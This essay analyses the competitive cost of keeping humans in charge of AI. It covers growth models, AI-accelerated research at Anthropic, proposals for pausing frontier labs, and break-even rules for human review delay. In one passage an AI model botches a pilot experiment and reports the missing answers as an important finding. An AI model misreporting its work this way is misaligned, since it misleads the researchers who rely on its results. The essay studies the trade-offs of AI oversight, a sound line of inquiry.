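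Agent World: K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1 − α)

K is the stock of capital such as machines and buildings, A the level of technology, H the number of human workers and α the share of output that goes to capital. N is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people, where ω is between one and ten. H grows at the same rate as the population, 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% later, while N can grow much faster.

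In the model, tools likewise help existing researchers find ideas sooner, whereas agents increase the number of researchers. Sytsma also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs more and more research effort. In Agent World, agents can supply that effort without the delay of raising and training more people.

Sytsma ran the model many times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though the study elsewhere gives the figure as three or nearly four. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, all of which had inefficient agents and scarce computing power.

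The average factor of 3.6 is higher than the typical result. A steady gap of 3.8 points makes an economy about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and a gap of 2.6 points makes it 1.7 times as large. The average is presumably higher because growth explodes in a few runs, some of which end with Agent World larger by several orders of magnitude.

Much of the result also follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma calls the advantage of agents unsurprising, because Tool World by definition depends on the growth of the human population. The model also assumes that Agent World's AI is safe, does what people want and replaces workers without social disruption. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits of agents, and estimates that safety or other advantages worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual output would justify staying with tools until 2045. If a disaster would cost 30 years' output,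 an extra 4 to 9% chance of it in Agent World would be enough to justify that choice.

In the model, growth improves only slightly when agents make up 10 to 50% of the research workforce, and the very large gains come above 90%. A country that keeps its people in charge would therefore grow only a little more slowly than a rival that automates half of its research, but much more slowly than one that automates nearly all of it.

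Sytsma compares two separate worlds and doesn't model trade between countries. An advice-only country could import goods, medicines and published ideas from a country with many agents, which would narrow the gap in technology. The advice-only country would still have fewer workers and less money to spend on an army or on computers.

### The limit in a laboratory

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a single laboratory. If human review takes a fifth of the work time and AI can't shorten it, the laboratory can never work more than five times as fast as before. Making everything else ten times faster makes the laboratory 3.6 times as fast overall, and making everything else a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times as fast. A rival without the review would get the full tenfold or hundredfold gain.

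The share of time an advice-only laboratory spends waiting for people depends on how often its work needs them. If an experiment runs for a day, a researcher who takes ten minutes to approve it adds only 0.7% to the total time. An agent that fixes faulty code may run it hundreds of times in an afternoon, and having a person start each attempt would slow the work far more. The laboratory could reduce this delay by having people start large batches of tests that follow a fixed script.

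### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

The best public evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test results, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

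The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the assessment to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If speed-ups multiply, this is about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Under the group's most aggressive earlier model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

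Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, the whole group thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Several simple extrapolations also pointed to 2027, but the METR assessment was the largest single influence, so much of the change rests on evidence few people have seen.

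A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasoning:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computation. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to do so two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
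3. Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up rises to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelve times, but this is weak support, since METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging such speed-ups.

Cotra's reasoning also helps to estimate what human review costs. Suppose algorithms and training computation each supplied half of a laboratory's earlier progress. If the researchers' work becomes u times as fast, the laboratory's overall pace is then

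½ + ½ × √u

times what it was. The table compares a laboratory in which people review a fifth of the work with a rival that has no review. It leaves out the third step, in which ideas run out sooner.

| Speed-up of the work AI can do | Pace with human review | Pace without review | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.05 times |
| 10 times | 1.44 | 2.08 | 1.44 times |
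| 100 times | 1.60 | 5.50 | 3.4 times |

At roughly the speed-up that Cotra infers for 2026, the cautious laboratory would need 44% more progress from each round of research to keep up, which may be possible with better ideas. If AI became a hundred times as fast as the researchers it helped, better ideas would hardly be enough. But Anthropic still has human researchers, so an advice-only laboratory could presumably get part of the recent speed-up too.

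### Where people still do better

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models on work its employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. A person would have had to correct or reject every piece of work.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but didn't let them write enough text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher checking the work might have noticed the mistake in minutes, while a laboratory that let agents plan the next experiment from this result could have wasted weeks.

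Epoch repeated the exercise in November, and again none of six models met the standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 82%, which is 17 points above the best score a month earlier if the two rounds are comparable. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence in another Epoch test that AI cannot yet do so.

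These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and models are worst at open-ended work. A laboratory can also gain a lot from AI that still needs correction. But human review is most valuable while models make such mistakes. Epoch already leaves some of its basic chart-making to AI because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right the first time.

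The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that progress in algorithms also depends on computing power for experiments, which researchers can't create by thinking faster.

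Cotra's square root already partly accounts for this, but Erdil's bottleneck could be tighter. In the extreme case, extra labour adds nothing once every chip is busy. An advice-only laboratory with as many chips as its rival would then lose almost nothing by thinking slowly, and could win by choosing better experiments. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year is evidence against the extreme case, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s, when AI would have to take over the open-ended work as well.

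### Proposals to slow every laboratory

Some people in the industry want all the laboratories to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would make a slowdown possible without requiring one immediately.

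Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading laboratories. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and the government could block dangerous training. A laboratory that built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

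David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect established companies. The objection has some force, since a rich company can survive a 90-day wait more easily than a start-up that depends on its next model. But the wait would delay the leaders too. If they only wanted to keep newcomers out, they would drop the wait and use other means, such as testing requirements.

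Lifland and colleagues want the opposite change, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. Ninety days might be enough to test a model for dangerous behaviour, but probably not to solve that problem.

Regulators would also have to decide which models count as "much stronger". An exchange can measure a fall in prices immediately, but even people with access to Anthropic's data struggled to tell whether its research had sped up twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said in August that its research had sped up "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of its report said it was plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of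 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

A company could also avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of one large one. The law would have to count improvements since the last wait, and the evaluators would need tests that the company couldn't choose for itself.

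### Whether a 90-day wait would level the field

Suppose an advice-only laboratory needs 60 more days than its rival to build each generation of models, and both must then wait 90 days before starting the next.

| Rival's building time | Rival's advantage in speed without a wait | Rival's advantage with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.33 times | 1.22 times |
| 90 days | 1.67 times | 1.33 times |
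| 30 days | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 days | 7 times | 1.6 times |

The 90-day wait, which AI can't shorten, helps the slower laboratory most when its rival is very fast. By Amdahl's law, each generation would still take the rival at least 90 days, so it could complete at most about four a year even if building a model took no time.

The advice-only laboratory would catch up if its staff spent their extra 60 days checking the finished model, because they could do that during the wait. They couldn't make up time lost during the research itself in this way, for example from starting experiments by hand. The laboratory should therefore leave its slowest human checks until the end of each generation wherever it safely can.

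These figures overstate the benefit, because research wouldn't stop during the wait. The rival could continue with agents based on its previous model, and they would still work faster than people. The advice-only laboratory would probably have to wait for its new adviser as well, since a model that proposes experiments also helps build its successor. Exempting advice from the wait would favour the slower, advice-only laboratory, but evaluators would have to make sure that its people were really making the decisions.

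The wait also has to apply abroad. If foreign laboratories are about six months behind, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 could erase the American lead. Foreign laboratories that learn from American models would slow down somewhat too, but those that do their own research would not. An advice-only laboratory could then keep pace with its American rivals and still lose to a foreign one that never had to wait.

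## Which competitions reaction speed decides

The harm that delay does depends partly on how much time there is to act. A market maker has microseconds to withdraw a stale quote, while a pension fund may have weeks to decide whether to buy a share. The harm also depends on how serious a loss would be, whether the loser can recover, whether preparation could have made a quick reaction unnecessary, and whether anyone can make the rivals wait too.

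| Contest | Decision window | Human delay | Cost of a loss | Can the loser recover? | Can preparation replace reaction? | Can anyone set a common pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniping stale quotes | Microseconds | 0.2 seconds or more | About £2 a race | Yes, but not from losing every race | Yes, with code approved beforehand | The exchange |
| Long-term investing | Days to months | Hours | A small part of the gain | Yes | Little need | The exchange, during halts |
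| Fighting game | 0.2 seconds | A second or more | One match | Yes | Partly, with a prewritten program | The game's developer |
| Cyber espionage | Mostly up to the attacker | 2–20 minutes a review | Lost time | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Stopping an intruder | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at worst | About 10 minutes | A breached network | Usually | Largely, with updates, barriers and isolation rules | No |
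| Missile defence at sea | 14–67 seconds for one shot | About 15 seconds | A ship and its crew | No | Partly, with narrow firing rules and earlier warning | No |
| Close air combat | Seconds or less | A second or more | An aircraft and perhaps its pilot | The air force can | Partly, by avoiding close fights | No |
| Choosing bombing targets | Minutes to days | 5 minutes or more | One missed target | Usually | Mostly, with target lists and more reviewers | No |
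| Nuclear alarm | About 15 minutes, or days if the weapons can survive an attack | Minutes | Possibly a country | No | Largely, with weapons that can survive | Only by agreement |
| AI research | No fixed deadline | Minutes to weeks per round | Slower growth | While it can copy its rivals | Partly | Perhaps, by law |

A shorter window doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. The race with the shortest window is worth about £2, while a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy a country that had days to decide. Reaction speed decides a contest when people need more time than the window allows and neither preparing in advance nor holding all competitors to the same pace can help. Close air combat comes nearest to meeting these conditions. Missile defence would also come close for a navy that refused to let any machine fire by itself.

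### A break-even rule

Many contests fall between these extremes, and an opportunity loses value gradually while a person decides. If it loses half its value every h minutes, an actor that takes d minutes longer than its rival breaks even when its decisions are worth

2^(d/h)

times as much as the rival's. The formula also gives the longest delay that better advice can pay for. If the advice makes decisions Q times as valuable, that delay is h × log₂(Q).

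| Time in which half the value disappears | How much better decisions must be after a 10-minute delay | Delay that 20% better decisions pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | Out of reach | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 minute | 1,024 times | 16 seconds |
| 29 minutes | 1.27 times | 7.6 minutes |
| 1 day | 1.005 times | 6.3 hours |
| 30 days | 1.0002 times | 8 days |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such half-lives for most contests. The 29 minutes is CrowdStrike's average breakout time. If an intruder is equally likely to break out at every moment, a 29-minute average means that half of intruders have broken out after 20 minutes. Decisions must then be 1.4 times as good to make up for a ten-minute delay.

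There is also a limit to how much better a decision can be. If a rival's agent gets 80% of the possible value, a perfect adviser could do only 1.25 times as well. At a half-life of 29 minutes, that advantage makes up for a delay of just over nine minutes, so a person who needs ten falls behind even with perfect advice. Against a better agent that gets 95% of the possible value, perfect advice makes up for a delay of only about two minutes.

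The rule fails in winner-takes-all races and against fixed deadlines, where a late decision is worth nothing however good it is.

The rule also understates repeated small losses. Suppose a trading firm buys at £99 and sells at £100, and its delay lowers the selling price by 2%, to £98. Under the rule, the firm needs decisions only about 2% better to make up for the delay, but until it finds them it loses £1 on every trade. At one trade a minute, it loses £10,000 in about a month.

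In research, where the losses compound, an actor that falls 2% short in every round will be about 2.7 times behind after 50 rounds.

### Changing the contest

Besides improving the decision at the last moment, an adviser can reduce d by preparing a response beforehand, or increase h by steering its user towards slower contests.

Preparation works best when the defender gets a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws by itself, to let them repair their programs before the model's public release. Mantell and Stewart reported in July that 21 notable organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, though some of the rise may have other causes. Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar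 strength, came out about nine weeks after the partners got access. A partner that spent a week checking each repair would still have had a head start of about eight weeks.

A pre-authorised rule removes the delay but responds less intelligently than a person with an adviser. It is still the better choice if it captures more than 2^(−d/h) of the value the person's decision would have had without delay, where d is the delay and h is the time it takes for half the value to disappear. With a half-life of 29 minutes, a rule has to be 79% as good to beat a person who takes ten minutes, but only 24% as good to beat one who takes an hour. With a half-life of one minute, almost any rule that does more good than harm beats a ten-minute decision.

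An actor can also move to a slower contest, as human traders did when they left sniping to machines and looked for shares worth holding for months. But a slower market may be smaller, and rivals with good advisers can enter it too. A state has less choice, because an attacker may decide where and how fast to fight.

When the actor can't avoid losing the first round, reserves give people time to decide what to do next. These include backups that an intruder can't reach, cash to survive a bad month and weapons that survive a first strike.

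### First movers in business

Economists have studied whether moving first gives companies an advantage, usually over years rather than minutes. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, traces the benefits to technological leadership, control of scarce assets and customers' reluctance to switch. It also explains that followers can win by copying the pioneer's work cheaply, waiting until it is clear what customers want, and adopting newer technology while the pioneer stays committed to its old investments.

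*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers failed. The companies that became early market leaders did much better, though they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Earlier studies had found larger advantages for pioneers partly because they left out companies that failed.

This evidence suggests that an advice-only company can compete despite launching products later, provided it can copy what works. It doesn't show the same for a company that responds to every price change more slowly than its competitors. Copying is also hard when a pioneer has bought the only suitable land or most of the available computer chips.

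### Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 surprised the Americans but began a war that Japan lost. At 7:02 that morning, radar operators saw a large group of aircraft more than 200 km away. The officer who took their call assumed these were American bombers due from California. The bombing began about 50 minutes later. Faster reactions would have helped only if someone had recognised the attack, and a ten-minute discussion that reached the right answer would have left 40 minutes to prepare. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the Americans had plenty of relevant signals but couldn't pick them out from the irrelevant ones. A good adviser might have helped them do that.

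The attack killed about 2,400 Americans and damaged or sank all eight battleships in the harbour. But the aircraft carriers were at sea, and the fuel stores and repair yards survived. Six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service.

Six months later, American codebreakers worked out that Japan's next target was Midway, a small island base northwest of Hawaii. Their advice arrived early enough for Admiral Chester Nimitz to have three carriers waiting near the island, including one that the Pearl Harbor yard had patched up in about three days. In the battle, Japan lost four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. By the time Japan surrendered in 1945, the United States had put 17 new large carriers into service.

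The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's in 1941. The comparison with Pearl Harbor calls for caution mainly because the United States, though slow to react, could outbuild Japan, whereas an advice-only state might face a rival that both reacts and grows faster. The state's reserves would then give it time, but the gap would keep widening unless it used that time to copy the rival or agree on limits.

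Reserves also help only if the war lasts long enough to use them. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and the war ended within six days, before Egypt could replace its aircraft. Two wars are too few to show how often surprise attacks succeed in the end, but they are a reason to compare the time needed to recover with the time the war is likely to last.

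Richard Betts found in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that victims of surprise attacks had often been warned, and he blamed leaders' reluctance to believe the warnings or act on them quickly. An AI adviser could give an earlier and clearer warning, but it couldn't make a hesitant government respond.

### When both sides have the same model

As Gwern points out, an agent can always act as an adviser. A rival with the same model therefore gets the same advice. Under the break-even rule, a slower actor whose decisions are only as valuable as its rival's can't make up for any delay. It then has to rely on preparation, shared limits or its rival's mistakes.

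The human check can itself make decisions better. Suppose both sides use a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and a person with independent information catches 80% of its mistakes without rejecting any good suggestions. A right action gains one unit, and the cost of a wrong one varies:

| Loss from a wrong action | Average result without a check | Average result with a check | Delay the check pays for at a half-life of 29 minutes |
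|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.80 | 0.88 | 4 minutes |
| 5 units | 0.40 | 0.80 | 29 minutes |
| 10 units | −0.10 | 0.70 | Any delay |

In the last row, the unchecked agent does harm on average, like the smaller trading models that Kang and colleagues tested. Waiting is therefore easiest to justify where a wrong action does much more harm than a right one does good, as in a nuclear crisis.

This advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time and each mistake lost five units, the same check would raise the average from 0.94 to 0.98, which would offset a delay of less than two minutes.

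### How long a lead in quality lasts

The leading developers have rarely kept a large advantage over one another in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

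In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 points, with Google's at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch AI had estimated earlier that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate Google's three-point gap equals about 11 weeks of progress. This conversion is rough, because Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones in 2026 by an average of eight points, or four months. At that rate, three points equal only about six weeks.

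Larger gaps separate the leaders from everyone else. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the public frontier on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its developer released it a month earlier. The gap grew because a model falls another day behind every day until its successor arrives.

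The estimated gap depends as much on the test as on the date. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated in July that the earlier Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on one index and four to five months behind on another. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

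Each of these gaps is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability. To estimate how long its advantage will last, a leader needs to know when the follower will reach the leader's present level. In July, scaling01 expected the leading Chinese laboratories to match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after its April release. They may have matched it sooner. In Raschka's comparison, which uses a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, on 4 November. That would mean Mythos Preview's lead lasted about seven months at most.

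Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, so closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If decisions improved in the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, that lead would offset a 23-minute human delay at a half-life of 29 minutes. A seven-week lead would offset about eight minutes. But Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Most urgent decisions take far less time than that, so the better model may add little to them.

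A lead helps an advice-only actor only if its rivals can't use the same model. Anyone can rent the best public model, including a company that will let it act unattended. Rivals can't rent a private model, and private models may be further ahead than public scores suggest. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before Fable 5 gave the public something similar. An advice-only laboratory with such a model could use those weeks to strengthen its defences or plan its next experiments. But if its human checks added 60 days to each generation of models, they would use up more than half of that lead. The same delay would be longer than the seven weeks that a typical public leader stays in first place.
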